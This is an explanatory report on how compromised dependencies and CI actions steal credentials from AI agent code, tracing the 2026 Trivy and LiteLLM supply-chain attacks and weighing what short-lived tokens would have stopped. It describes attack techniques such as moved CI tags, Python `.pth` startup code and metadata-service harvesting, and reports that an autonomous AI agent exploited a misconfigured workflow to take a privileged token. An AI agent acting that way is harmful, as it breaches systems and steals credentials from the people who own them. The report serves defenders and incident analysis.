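# Credential theft through compromised dependencies and CI pipelines in AI agent code, and what short-lived sessions protect

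## How agent code holds credentials and how a dependency can read them

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model, carries out the actions the model requests, and returns the results to the model until the task is done. The program needs credentials to act on anything outside itself. Most of its code comes from dependencies, which are third-party packages that the program installs and runs with its own permissions. Developers test and publish agents through CI pipelines, which are automated jobs that run when the code changes and download more outside code. Anyone who can add malicious code to one of these packages or build tools can usually read the credentials stored in the same environment. Attackers did this repeatedly in 2026, and their targets included Microsoft's Agent Framework and LiteLLM, a library that routes requests to many model providers.

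The model normally runs on its provider's servers, while the agent code runs as an ordinary process on the developer's side. In a loop, this process sends text to the provider and receives a reply that may name a tool and its inputs. If it does, the process runs the tool and adds the output to the next request. A tool may query a database, call a cloud service or change a code repository, and each of these requires its own credential. A typical agent therefore holds a model provider key, which authorises calls to the model and bills them to the owner; cloud credentials, which give access to storage and machines; a source-code token, which lets it read repositories and often write to them; and a database password.

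Many of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. According to Okta, which sells identity software that addresses the problem, developers and administrators repeatedly connect agents to production systems with static tokens stored in configuration files. These tokens don't expire soon and work from any network address, so a copy works as well as the original.

### Long-lived keys and session tokens

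A long-lived key stays valid for months or until someone revokes it, while a session token covers one session and expires by itself after minutes or hours. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers both long-term access keys, which never expire, and temporary credentials, which include a security token with an expiry time. Their identifiers start with different prefixes, AKIA for long-term keys and ASIA for temporary ones, so anyone looking at a leaked file can tell which kind it holds. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, AWS generates temporary credentials on request, and they last from a few minutes to several hours. Anyone who holds one, including a thief, can use it almost exactly like a permanent key until it expires, after which AWS rejects every call made with it.

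Model providers now offer the same choice. Anthropic's *Authentication* page recommends a static key for local development, scripts and servers whose owner controls secret storage, and a short-lived token for production workloads and CI pipelines. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* guide, a program gets the short-lived token by presenting a signed statement of its identity from a platform such as a cloud provider or GitHub. Anthropic checks the statement against the customer's rules and returns the token. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* guide describes a similar exchange. Developers who still give a production agent a permanent model key in late 2026 therefore do so mostly out of habit or convenience.

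Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it doesn't stop other code on the machine from reading the credential.

### Why the operating system does not keep them apart

Operating systems isolate user accounts and processes from one another, but not the packages inside a process. Once an agent loads a dependency into its process, the two share the same memory and permissions. Even a date-formatting library can then read the agent's variables, open any file the agent can open, and make network connections as the agent.

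Keeping credentials in a separate process offers limited protection if that process runs under the same user account. According to the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, the kernel lets one process inspect another only if their user and group identities match or the caller holds a special privilege. The target must also not have opted out of inspection, and no additional security module may deny the request. Two ordinary programs started from the same account normally pass these checks. The Linux kernel's *Yama* documentation calls this a "particularly troubling weakness" because one compromised application can extract credentials from the user's other running programs.

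Yama is a security module that restricts which processes a process may attach to. By default, a process may attach to its own descendants but not to unrelated processes, which blocks the usual way of taking over another process. But reading the environment variables another process started with, where developers very often put keys, counts as a lesser "read" operation, which Yama does not restrict.

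### Where the secrets sit

An environment variable is a named value given to a program when it starts. It is convenient for keys because it keeps them out of the source code, and child processes inherit it by default, including the shell commands an agent runs as tools. Linux also exposes each process's environment as a readable file, subject to the same-user check just described. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), the file holds only the values from when the program started, so a key loaded later does not appear there. But if the program loaded the key from a `.env` file, a plain text list of settings in the project folder, any other program under the same account can generally read that file too.

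The targets of one real credential stealer give a fair idea of where else credentials are kept. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), from the security company Wiz, describes the malware, which someone had added to Microsoft's package that November. It collected environment variables with names containing words such as TOKEN, SECRET or OPENAI, then searched the environments of up to 300 other processes. It also took up to 60 credential files, including saved logins for cloud tools, package managers and Git, and `.env` files from folders where applications are commonly stored.

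The stealer also took credentials from the cloud metadata service, which required no stored secret. This service is an internal address where programs on a cloud machine can look up information about the machine and get temporary credentials for the role its owner has assigned to it. The address can't be reached from outside, but the service requires no password, and AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns that "potentially any software running on the instance" can view the data. Amazon's newer version requires programs to request a token first, but local malware can do that as easily as the agent can. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, the LiteLLM malware did. The credentials are session tokens that expire, but AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says new ones are available at least five minutes before the old ones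 expire, so malware that stays on the machine can collect those too.

GitHub's *Compromised runners* guide lists further places where secrets appear on a runner, the machine that executes a CI job: the environment, memory, and the script files that the runner generates on disk when a workflow inserts a secret directly into a command. GitHub removes secrets from memory if the workflow never references them, but acknowledges that a determined attacker can collect the rest. The runner also gives jobs root access by design, so limits on reading another process's memory offer little protection there. GitHub's bug bounty rules call a job "a single trust domain". Any step that runs code can already read the job's token, its files and the secrets passed to it, so GitHub pays no reward for reports that one step can access another's data. The job's token expires when the job ends, but an attacker can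 automate the theft and use the token within a fraction of a second.

### Installation, import and every start of Python

Hostile code has to run before it can read anything, and a package gives it three openings.

A dependency can first run code at installation. Packages for npm, the main registry for JavaScript, may include a script that runs as soon as installation finishes, and a fake utility from the group behind the LiteLLM attack used this kind of script. Python packages distributed as source code can run build steps at the same stage. A wheel, Python's prebuilt format, only copies files into place, so code in a poisoned wheel can't run until after installation.

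Malicious code may run only when a program imports, or loads, the package. Python executes all of a module's top-level code on import, so the program need not call any function in the package. The first poisoned LiteLLM release carried its malware in the module that starts the gateway, so the malware would not have run on a machine that had installed the package but never loaded that module.

Trend Micro found that the attackers closed this gap thirteen minutes later with a second release that added a `.pth` file. Python reads `.pth` files from its package directory whenever it starts. These files mainly list extra folders to search for modules, but for historical reasons Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". According to Python's *site* documentation, such lines run at every start, whether or not the program uses the package. One compromised dependency in a shared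 environment can therefore run inside an unrelated backup script or test. A startup switch disables this mechanism, but it also stops Python from adding the directory where dependencies are installed to its search path, so few agents could run with it.

Python's developers have begun to retire executable `.pth` lines. Warsaw (2026) cited recent supply-chain attacks in *PEP 829* and proposed replacing these lines with a separate file type, `.start`, which names a function to call at startup. Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, deprecates the old lines but still runs them in most cases; version 3.18 will ignore them. The new files make startup code easier to find and audit, but Warsaw acknowledged that a malicious package could still execute code through them. When Python's Steering Council accepted the proposal, it wrote in the PEP's forum thread that the changes "do not materially alter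 the broader threat model".

### CI actions that change without an edit

Malicious code can also enter through a CI pipeline without a package upgrade. A workflow, the file that lists a pipeline's steps, often calls CI actions, which are reusable steps, frequently written by outsiders, that the job downloads and runs. The workflow names the action and usually a version tag, such as "v3", which points to one commit (a saved state of the code) in the action author's repository. Whoever controls that repository can point the tag at a different commit. The next run then fetches the new code, even though the workflow file has not changed and its owner has had nothing to review.

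On 19 March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source security scanner that thousands of projects run in their pipelines. Trend Micro reported that they used credentials the maintainers had not fully invalidated after an earlier breach to move 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's CI action to malicious commits. The malicious code searched the memory of the runner's worker process for secrets before the real scan ran and printed its normal output.

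The remedy is to identify the action's commit by its full SHA, a long hash computed from the commit's contents. An attacker needs only write access to the repository to move a tag, but would have to defeat the hash function to put other code behind the same SHA. GitHub's *Secure use* guide recommends full SHAs for this reason and cautions users to check that the commit belongs to the action's own repository, not a fork. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to make workflows fail if they use an action that isn't pinned to a full SHA. GitHub (2025) announced at the same time that it was introducing immutable releases, whose tags nobody can move after publication.

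GitHub's automatic vulnerability alerts do not cover actions pinned to a fingerprint, so a team that doesn't review its pins may keep running code with a known vulnerability. Pinning also doesn't control what the action downloads while it runs. It does protect against a moved tag, and fixing exact package versions gives similar protection against a poisoned upgrade. Okta noted that the March LiteLLM releases reached only people who installed or upgraded during a window of a few hours and had not pinned an earlier version.

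### One bad package and four credentials

Suppose a small company runs an agent that handles bug reports. It reads a report, looks up the customer in a database, gets a diagnosis from a model, and proposes a fix in the company's code repository. It runs on a rented cloud machine and saves its logs to cloud storage. The model key is in the agent's environment, and the repository token is in a `.env` file. A helper process, running under the same user account, connects to the database and holds the password in its own environment. The company stores no cloud key; the agent requests session credentials from the metadata service when it needs them.

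The agent also uses a date-formatting package and is set to accept any newer version of it. A thief publishes a malicious release as a wheel, and the company's routine update installs it. Installation only copies a `.pth` file into Python's package directory. When the agent restarts, Python reads the file and runs the hidden code before the agent's own program starts. Within seconds, the code gathers the four credentials and sends them out in one encrypted web request.

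| What leaves the machine | Where the package found it | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider key | The agent's own environment | When someone revokes it |
| Source-code token | The `.env` file | When someone revokes it, or after months |
| Database password | The helper process's environment | When someone changes it |
| Cloud session credentials | The metadata service, on request | By themselves, within hours |

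The agent then starts as usual and answers its first bug report correctly. This theft can succeed even when the model works correctly, unlike prompt injection, in which hostile text steers a model into misusing its tools.

Moving the model key from the environment into the `.env` file would not have protected it, because the package read both. Running the database helper under a separate user account would have kept its password out of reach, provided the agent did not run as root. The stolen password may be useless outside the company's network if the database refuses outside connections. The stolen cloud credentials expire the same day, but the `.pth` file remains and can fetch new ones from the metadata service at the next restart.

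## March 2026: a stolen publishing token and the poisoned LiteLLM package

The attack on LiteLLM began in the project behind the security scanner Trivy, more than three weeks before the poisoned package appeared. On 19 March 2026, attackers moved Trivy's version tags, and a criminal group called TeamPCP collected secrets from pipelines that ran the altered scanner. On 24 March, the group used a stolen token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Several steps relied on credentials stolen days or weeks earlier that still worked, so the case is a good test of what shorter credential lifetimes would have changed.

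### An incomplete rotation

In late February, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in the GitHub repository of Aqua Security's Trivy. The workflow started a job with the project's own privileges whenever an outsider proposed a change. If such a job also runs code from the proposal, the outsider can read the project's secrets. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the attacker was an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw, which obtained a privileged personal access token. This type of GitHub credential carries a user's permissions and often stays valid for months. StepSecurity's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* dates the incident to 28 February and reports that it ended in a takeover of the repository.

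Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials, issuing new ones and revoking the old. Anyone holding an old token that still works during a rotation may be able to copy the new secrets. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Aqua did not revoke everything at once, the rotation took a few days, and the attacker could have taken new secrets during that time. Nobody has published proof that this happened.

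Accounts also differ on how TeamPCP got access. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes one attacker who got in through credentials the rotation had missed. SOCRadar says TeamPCP exploited access that a different actor had first gained, while Akamai says the group used the February token itself. In all three accounts, a credential from February or early March still worked on 19 March.

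### Rewritten tags and exposed runners

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved all but one of the tags of Trivy's CI action, and all seven tags of a companion action that installs the scanner. They also used a compromised automation account to publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. Snyk counted 75 of 76 tags moved in the main action, and Aqua counted 76 of 77. Aqua's count is better supported because Aqua owns the repository and the vulnerability entry gives the same number, although the figure 75 also appears in a technical passage on Aqua's page.

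Aqua says that tag escaped because it already pointed to the commit the attackers were building on and because GitHub's immutable releases protected it. But GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the poisoned tags. Aqua suspects the attackers published immutable releases after moving the tags, which would have locked the malicious code in place. The attackers also copied the author, date and message of each original commit, so anyone glancing at the history would have seen nothing new.

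The malware searched memory only on runners hosted by GitHub. On runners that companies operate themselves, it searched more than 50 file locations for secrets, including cloud logins, SSH keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro pointed out that a security scanner needs broad read access to do its normal work, which makes it an unusually good place to hide credential-stealing malware.

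The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled Aqua's. If that failed, it looked for a GitHub token, created a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the data there. This fallback needed a user's personal access token, because the default token that GitHub issues to each job can't create repositories. That protection came from the job token's narrow permissions. A short lifetime would not have helped, because the malware acted while the job was still running.

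Aqua reported that it had contained the attack by about 20:38 UTC. But according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634*, the malicious scanner stayed available until about 21:42 and the main CI action until about 05:40 the next morning, roughly 12 hours after the attackers moved its tags. Aqua's second attempt to shut the attackers out was also incomplete, and on 22 March they uploaded two more malicious versions of Trivy to Docker Hub, a registry for packaged applications. Those versions stayed up for about ten hours. The attackers also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

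### How LiteLLM's publishing token got out

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the theft to three weaknesses in their pipeline. The pipeline installed Trivy without pinning its version, ran all its steps in one shared environment on CircleCI, a CI provider, and kept the credentials for publishing releases in that environment as static secrets. As a result, Trivy could read the PyPI token, even though a scanner has no need to publish anything.

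Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, found that the job that ran the scanner could access more than 230 secrets. These included the publishing credentials, cloud keys, production database addresses and keys for dozens of model providers. They also included tokens for two secrets managers, which store other credentials, so a thief could potentially have used the tokens to collect more.

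The date of the theft is less certain than most accounts suggest. Proulx, of the security company Boost Security, inspected the CircleCI logs and found that every run he sampled between 19 and 24 March had installed Trivy 0.69.3, the clean version. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows didn't use the Trivy action either, so the moved tags could not have affected them. The remaining possibility is that a CI job or someone on a developer's machine downloaded the malicious scanner directly from GitHub or as a Docker image. LiteLLM's explanation is still the most plausible one, and PyPI repeats it, but nobody has identified the run in which the token was stolen.

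Those logs do not fit SOCRadar's account, in which LiteLLM's pipeline installed the poisoned scanner through the system package manager and then published the bad releases itself. That account also conflicts with LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which says the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded straight to PyPI. Direct upload is better supported, because Proulx found no release tags on GitHub for the two versions. If Trivy was the source, the attackers stole the token between the evening of 19 March and the morning of 24 March, and held it for less than five days before using it.

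### What the two releases did

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7, whose malware ran only when a program loaded the gateway module. At 10:52 they uploaded version 1.82.8, with the `.pth` file that ran every time Python started. A team could receive either version without choosing LiteLLM, since agent frameworks such as CrewAI, OpenHands and DSPy install it as a dependency.

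The first of the payload's three stages collected environment variables, `.env` files, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and model provider keys, including those for OpenAI and Anthropic. It encrypted this data so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's.

The second stage targeted Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes can give each application a service account token for accessing the cluster's control system. SOCRadar reported that when the malware found a token, it read secrets from across the cluster and tried to start a privileged container on every machine, with access to that machine's disk. Whether these steps succeeded would have depended on the token's permissions. In a cluster with loose permissions, one agent with a compromised dependency could expose every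 other application.

The third stage installed a backdoor, a background service that started with the user's session and regularly checked for more programs to download. Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove it.

A bug exposed the attack. The `.pth` file started a second Python process to run the payload, that process read the same `.pth` file and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. InfoQ reported in *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) that Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the malware. The attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the attackers had not made the second release run in every Python process.

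The attackers tried to slow the response. A user posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. At 12:49 the attackers closed it from Dholakia's account, and 293 generic comments buried the discussion. Proulx found that many of the 123 accounts posting them appeared to belong to real developers, whose logins the group had probably stolen earlier. Between 12:58 and 13:01, the attackers made 70 of the company's private repositories public, some of which contained customers' production configurations. They also overwrote pages in 182 of Dholakia's personal repositories, so Proulx concluded that they held his personal access token and not just one for the company.

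### Exposure window, downloads and affected organisations

LiteLLM reported that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and many later accounts repeat this figure. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. A Snyk analysis reposted in Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* gives about three hours, and Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives about five and a half. Xygeni counted until PyPI deleted the files at around 16:00, but PyPI had already quarantined them, which stops new installations.

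PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the best figures, since PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. It reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. The timing fits the GitHub record, where Proulx noted that the package was still available when the attackers closed the warning at 12:49, more than two hours after the first upload.

The download count also fits a 152-minute window better than a 40-minute one. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions. To reach 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes, the two bad versions would have needed almost 3,000 a minute. Over 152 minutes, the rate is about 780 a minute, a little under half of normal traffic, which is plausible if about half of all installations take the newest version. The download count doesn't show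 how many victims there were, because one busy pipeline can account for hundreds of downloads.

The number of affected organisations is less certain. In August 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, obtained a 153 GB archive of the stolen data containing 433,909 files. It matched 118,829 captured runner environments to 2,488 company domains. CloudSEK, another security company, counted more than 2,500 organisations, but The Hacker News (2026) cautioned that its totals "are not a victim count". A match means that a file probably came from an organisation's systems, but it doesn't show that anyone used the credentials in the file. The true number of exposed organisations could be higher, because many files contain working passwords but nothing to identify their owner.

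SOCRadar analysed 2,188 organisations in the archive and found that 2,085 of them (95%) had lost data before 24 March, so GitGuardian (2026) can't be right in attributing the whole archive to LiteLLM's 40 minutes on PyPI. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers moved Trivy's tags, and the number of records rises on 22 and 23 March, when the malicious Docker images were online. These dates closely match Aqua's timeline, which makes SOCRadar's reading convincing that most of what the press called the LiteLLM breach was the Trivy breach.

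This leaves only 103 organisations in that data whose first recorded loss came on 24 March. This probably understates the effect of the LiteLLM packages, because developers' laptops are harder to match to a company than CI runners, and organisations hit through Trivy could also have installed LiteLLM. The campaign seems to have exposed more than 2,000 identifiable organisations, but there is no reliable count for LiteLLM alone.

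### Which links session tokens would have broken

The attackers used each credential in the chain some time after stealing it, and the length of that delay largely determines whether expiry would have helped.

| Stolen credential | Time between theft and use | If it had been a session token |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy's February access token | About 19 days | Expired |
| New secrets possibly copied during Aqua's rotation | About two to three weeks | Expired |
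| LiteLLM's PyPI token | Unknown, probably under five days | Very probably expired |
| Dholakia's GitHub token | Unknown | Probably expired |
| Kubernetes service account tokens | Seconds | Still valid |
| Keys taken from users of Trivy and LiteLLM | Hours to months | Mostly expired |

The first link matters most because everything after 19 March depended on it. A February token that lasted a few hours would have been useless by 1 March, and Aqua would have had far fewer credentials to rotate. However, the February attacker took over the repository while the token was fresh, and a more ambitious attacker could have moved the tags that same day. Expiry would have forced the attack to happen three weeks earlier, when TeamPCP may not have had its malware ready, but it would not have made the attack impossible.

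LiteLLM's PyPI token is a clearer case. Aqua published guidance for Trivy users on 20 March, four days before the attacker used the token, and LiteLLM could in principle have revoked the token then. But anyone who had checked the pipeline logs that Proulx later sampled would have seen the clean version of Trivy and might reasonably have decided there was nothing to revoke, whereas a token that expires by itself stops working even if nobody notices the theft.

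With trusted publishing, LiteLLM would have had no stored PyPI token to steal. But in April, PyPI listed only four platforms that supported the method, and CircleCI was not one of them, so LiteLLM first had to move its publishing job to another platform. A short-lived token would still not have been enough if the scanner had shared an environment with the publishing step, because malware running in a job that can request an upload token can request one and use it immediately.

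Session tokens would have changed little about what happened on users' machines on 24 March. The malware would still have run, and because it used Kubernetes tokens as soon as it found them, expiry could not have prevented it from spreading through a cluster. The backdoor could also fetch fresh cloud credentials after the first set had expired. The last record in SOCRadar's data is from 20:09 UTC that day, about seven hours after PyPI quarantined the package, and SOCRadar takes this as a sign that infected machines were still sending data.

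Credential lifetimes mattered again after the theft, because the attackers had far more data than they could use at once. Proulx thought they would need time to work through it. SOCRadar later found a broker offering the collection for sale on Telegram. The security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP, and the EU's cybersecurity service concluded that the Trivy compromise had led to the theft of about 92 GB of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account.

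The contents of the archive show how expiry limits the trade in stolen credentials. SOCRadar found tokens from GitHub Actions jobs belonging to 131 organisations, but these had stopped working when the jobs ended. It also found private keys from 481 organisations, older-style GitHub tokens from 184 and OpenAI keys from 157. These credentials usually work until someone revokes them, and the owners of the unidentified files may never learn that they need to do so.

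Other defences, such as pinning dependencies, would have kept the malicious code from being installed. LiteLLM's official Docker image pinned its dependencies, so its users were unaffected. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age, such as three days. The bad LiteLLM releases were available for less than three hours, so a one-day cooldown would have blocked them. In late July, GitHub added a three-day cooldown to Dependabot, its automatic update tool, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Cooldowns delay urgent security fixes unless the tool makes an exception for them, and they rely on somebody else finding the malware in the meantime. In this case, a crash on a machine that had installed the release led to the discovery.

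### LiteLLM's new pipeline

LiteLLM first replaced every credential the attackers could have reached, pinned its GitHub Actions and deleted about 6,000 unused branches. It stopped publishing for a week while Google's incident response company Mandiant and a smaller firm called Veria Labs examined the code. They found no malicious changes in the repository. LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 on 30 March from a rebuilt pipeline.

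The new design addresses the three weaknesses Dholakia and Jaff had named. Tests and security scans now run in isolated environments. Publishing happens in a separate repository, which makes it harder for code in a test job to reach the release credentials. Uploads to PyPI use trusted publishing, so no long-lived PyPI token remains. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* also introduced Docker release tags that nobody can change after publication, and LiteLLM began signing its Docker images so that users can check where they came from.

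These changes came quickly and address the March attack well, but they were not all in place at once. In *April Townhall Updates*, the company said it had "begun moving" to isolated environments. The changes also focused on the route from CI to PyPI and gave less protection to the people and services with authority over the pipeline, through which a separate attack got in that October.

### The group behind the attack

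TeamPCP became known in late 2025 for breaking into badly secured cloud systems and tampering with open-source packages. It used the credentials from each victim to poison the next package. Three days after poisoning LiteLLM, it poisoned the Python package of Telnyx, a telephone services company. The malicious versions stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. In May it claimed to have copied at least 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories after one of GitHub's developers installed a compromised extension.

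Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on 26 August 2026. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that they face 14 charges between them. The FBI describes the younger man as TeamPCP's alleged leader, according to SecurityWeek's *Australia Arrests 2 Alleged TeamPCP Hackers*. In July, he told KrebsOnSecurity that he had stopped committing crimes for the group in March, just before the LiteLLM attack, and that at least one other person had taken over. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and no public evidence establishes who uploaded the packages. Both men were due in court again on 18 September, according to The Stack.

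The arrests may not end the attacks. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told KrebsOnSecurity that TeamPCP was a loose community of skilled individuals rather than a crew with a single operator. Someone published the source code of the group's self-spreading malware in May, and TeamPCP then offered $1,000 to whoever used it to compromise the most popular packages.

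## October 2026: an unrevoked agent platform key and the second LiteLLM compromise

On 21 October 2026, seven months after the March attack, LiteLLM's own release pipeline published a malicious version of the package, 1.107.0. The attacker had taken control of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and so did not need to steal a PyPI token. The pipeline, which the company had rebuilt in the spring, built, signed and uploaded the malware. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, LiteLLM (2026) traced the attacker's control to a key the company had exposed in May and failed to revoke.

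Oliver Jensen, the company's director of security, and the engineer Mateo Wang wrote this account two days after the attack. They wrote that the attacker took a developer's GitHub token from an agent platform. On the first day, LiteLLM had believed that the attacker found the token in the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet, according to the Korean summary *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). That was a reasonable guess, since LiteLLM had reported a bug in March that could write callers' keys to logs in plain text.

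### A leaked key and an overwritten commit

The LiteLLM Agent Platform is an open-source tool for running AI agents on a company's own cloud machines. As an experiment, LiteLLM used a deployment of it to let agents write code and submit it as GitHub pull requests. Anyone with the deployment's master key could get into it. On 27 May, someone committed a configuration file containing that key to a public repository.

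The company noticed quickly and overwrote the commit with a force push, which replaces a branch's history. It also listed the exposed keys for revocation but never revoked the master key.

Overwriting a commit does not remove existing copies, and only revoking the key would have made those copies useless. Anyone may have downloaded the repository before the overwrite, and GitHub often still serves an overwritten commit to people who know its identifier. LiteLLM's account links to the commit by its identifier. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) includes a picture captioned as the leaked key.

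On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and extract its GitHub token. It is not known when they first found the key.

### The owner's GitHub token

To file a pull request, an agent only has to push a branch to a repository and open a proposal there, but the platform's token allowed far more. The GitHub CLI, GitHub's command-line program, had issued the token for the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act for them.

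An owner can change every repository in the organisation, remove members and switch off the rules that protect important branches. Because the attacker used the owner's account, their actions also looked like the owner's. LiteLLM could have set up a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and given it access only to the repositories where the agents worked.

A token can carry fewer rights than the person it represents, but LiteLLM said this one was "not scoped down". The attacker therefore had owner-level access to all of the organisation's repositories.

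Two-factor authentication did not help either. The GitHub CLI receives its token after the user passes the two-factor check, and GitHub doesn't repeat the check when a program presents the token. On its website, by contrast, GitHub asks logged-in users to confirm their identity again before certain sensitive actions. LiteLLM had left a copy of the token in an experimental service, and anyone who obtained that copy could use it without a second factor.

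### Two engineers' tokens from CI

The attacker moved on to LiteLLM's CI pipelines the same day. On GitHub, even an owner can't read back a secret stored for CI, but GitHub passes the secret to workflows that use it. An attacker with permission to run a workflow can therefore steal the secret from the workflow.

According to The Hacker News, the attacker added commits to throwaway branches in two repositories at 22:11 UTC. The commits started workflows that sent secrets to an address the attacker controlled. Both thefts took place within about a minute, and the attacker deleted the records of the runs minutes later.

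The stolen secrets included GitHub CLI tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer privileges. LiteLLM had again put personal credentials where automated jobs could read them. The attacker also obtained tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems for more keys, mainly keys for paid AI model APIs.

After March, LiteLLM had moved its publishing credentials out of the jobs that run tests and scans. But the engineers' tokens could start and approve a release, which made them nearly as valuable as publishing credentials.

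### How the pipeline came to build malware

The attacker held these tokens for almost eleven days before the malicious release. They first tried to change LiteLLM's separate publishing repository so that it would fetch the package's source code from somewhere else, but they could not get the change approved under the repository's strict rules.

Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October, early morning in California, they then used the owner's token to override the rules and pushed the change directly. The release workflow now took its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the company's real repository, "BerriAI/litellm".

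A release still needed someone to start it and someone to approve it. Normally, an authorised engineer starts it and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish releases and fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

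The relaxed rule made the attack easier, but the normal rule would probably not have prevented it. LiteLLM pointed out that an attacker with an owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule themselves. It believes the attacker used the engineers' identities to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit logs.

The attacker overrode the protection on the release repository, a conspicuous change, at least half an hour before the malware went out. An alert that paged someone whenever this happened might have stopped the release. Requiring the office device would have forced the attacker to make a second conspicuous change, but that would have helped only if someone was monitoring for such changes.

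### Exposure on 21 October

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the branch protection and redirects the release workflow |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious images appear on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry |
| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
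| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | The last malicious Docker tags are gone or point to clean images |

The package was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the Docker images for 2 hours and 34 minutes. Machluf reported the attack within half an hour of the upload, but LiteLLM took most of another hour to find out. The images stayed up longer because the company had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared at 13:41, after PyPI had blocked new installations but while people could still download the images.

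In March, users of the official Docker image had been safe because it pinned its dependencies. This time the official pipeline had built the image from malicious source code, so pinning dependencies did not protect them. The attack also reached people who had not requested version 1.107.0, because the general tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to it. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected.

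Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). If that figure covers only PyPI, the rate was about 470 a minute, compared with roughly 780 in March. More users may have pinned their versions or adopted a cooldown since then, but the download figures alone can't confirm this. A one-day cooldown on Python packages would have blocked the PyPI release, as it would have in March, but not the Docker images.

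### What the malware collected

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the release contained a credential stealer and a backdoor that both ran whenever Python started. The stealer used a `.pth` file, as in March. The backdoor used `sitecustomize.py`, which Python also loads at startup. Python 3.18 will stop running code from `.pth` files, which will block the first method but not the second.

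KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) lists what the stealer took: environment variables, SSH keys, logins for the large cloud services, CI secrets, passwords saved in browsers and tokens for AI coding tools. On a cloud machine, the stealer also requested the machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service. It encrypted everything and sent it to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's.

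The malware also read model provider keys from the LiteLLM gateway's database. Many companies run the gateway so that their agents don't each need a key for OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon. The gateway stores the keys and makes the calls for the agents, which keeps the keys out of the agents' environments. But the malware ran on the gateway itself, so one infected gateway could expose the provider keys of every team that used it.

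Reinstalling LiteLLM was not enough, so affected users had to delete the malicious files first, then install the clean version 1.106.2 and replace every secret the machine could reach.

### How soon the attacker tried the stolen credentials

Martin reports that, according to Wiz, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. The tests checked which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. Wiz said this fitted a pattern called LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on stolen cloud accounts at the owners' expense. It also fits the attacker's earlier search of LiteLLM's systems, which was mainly for keys to AI models. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

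The interval is useful for judging token lifetimes, but it starts at the upload, not at each theft. It ended four and a half hours after the upload, at about 16:10 UTC. If a company installed the package at 11:45 and lost its credentials immediately, they were more than four hours old by then. But the stealer ran at every Python start, so an infected machine could have sent newly issued credentials at 16:00, which would have been ten minutes old at 16:10.

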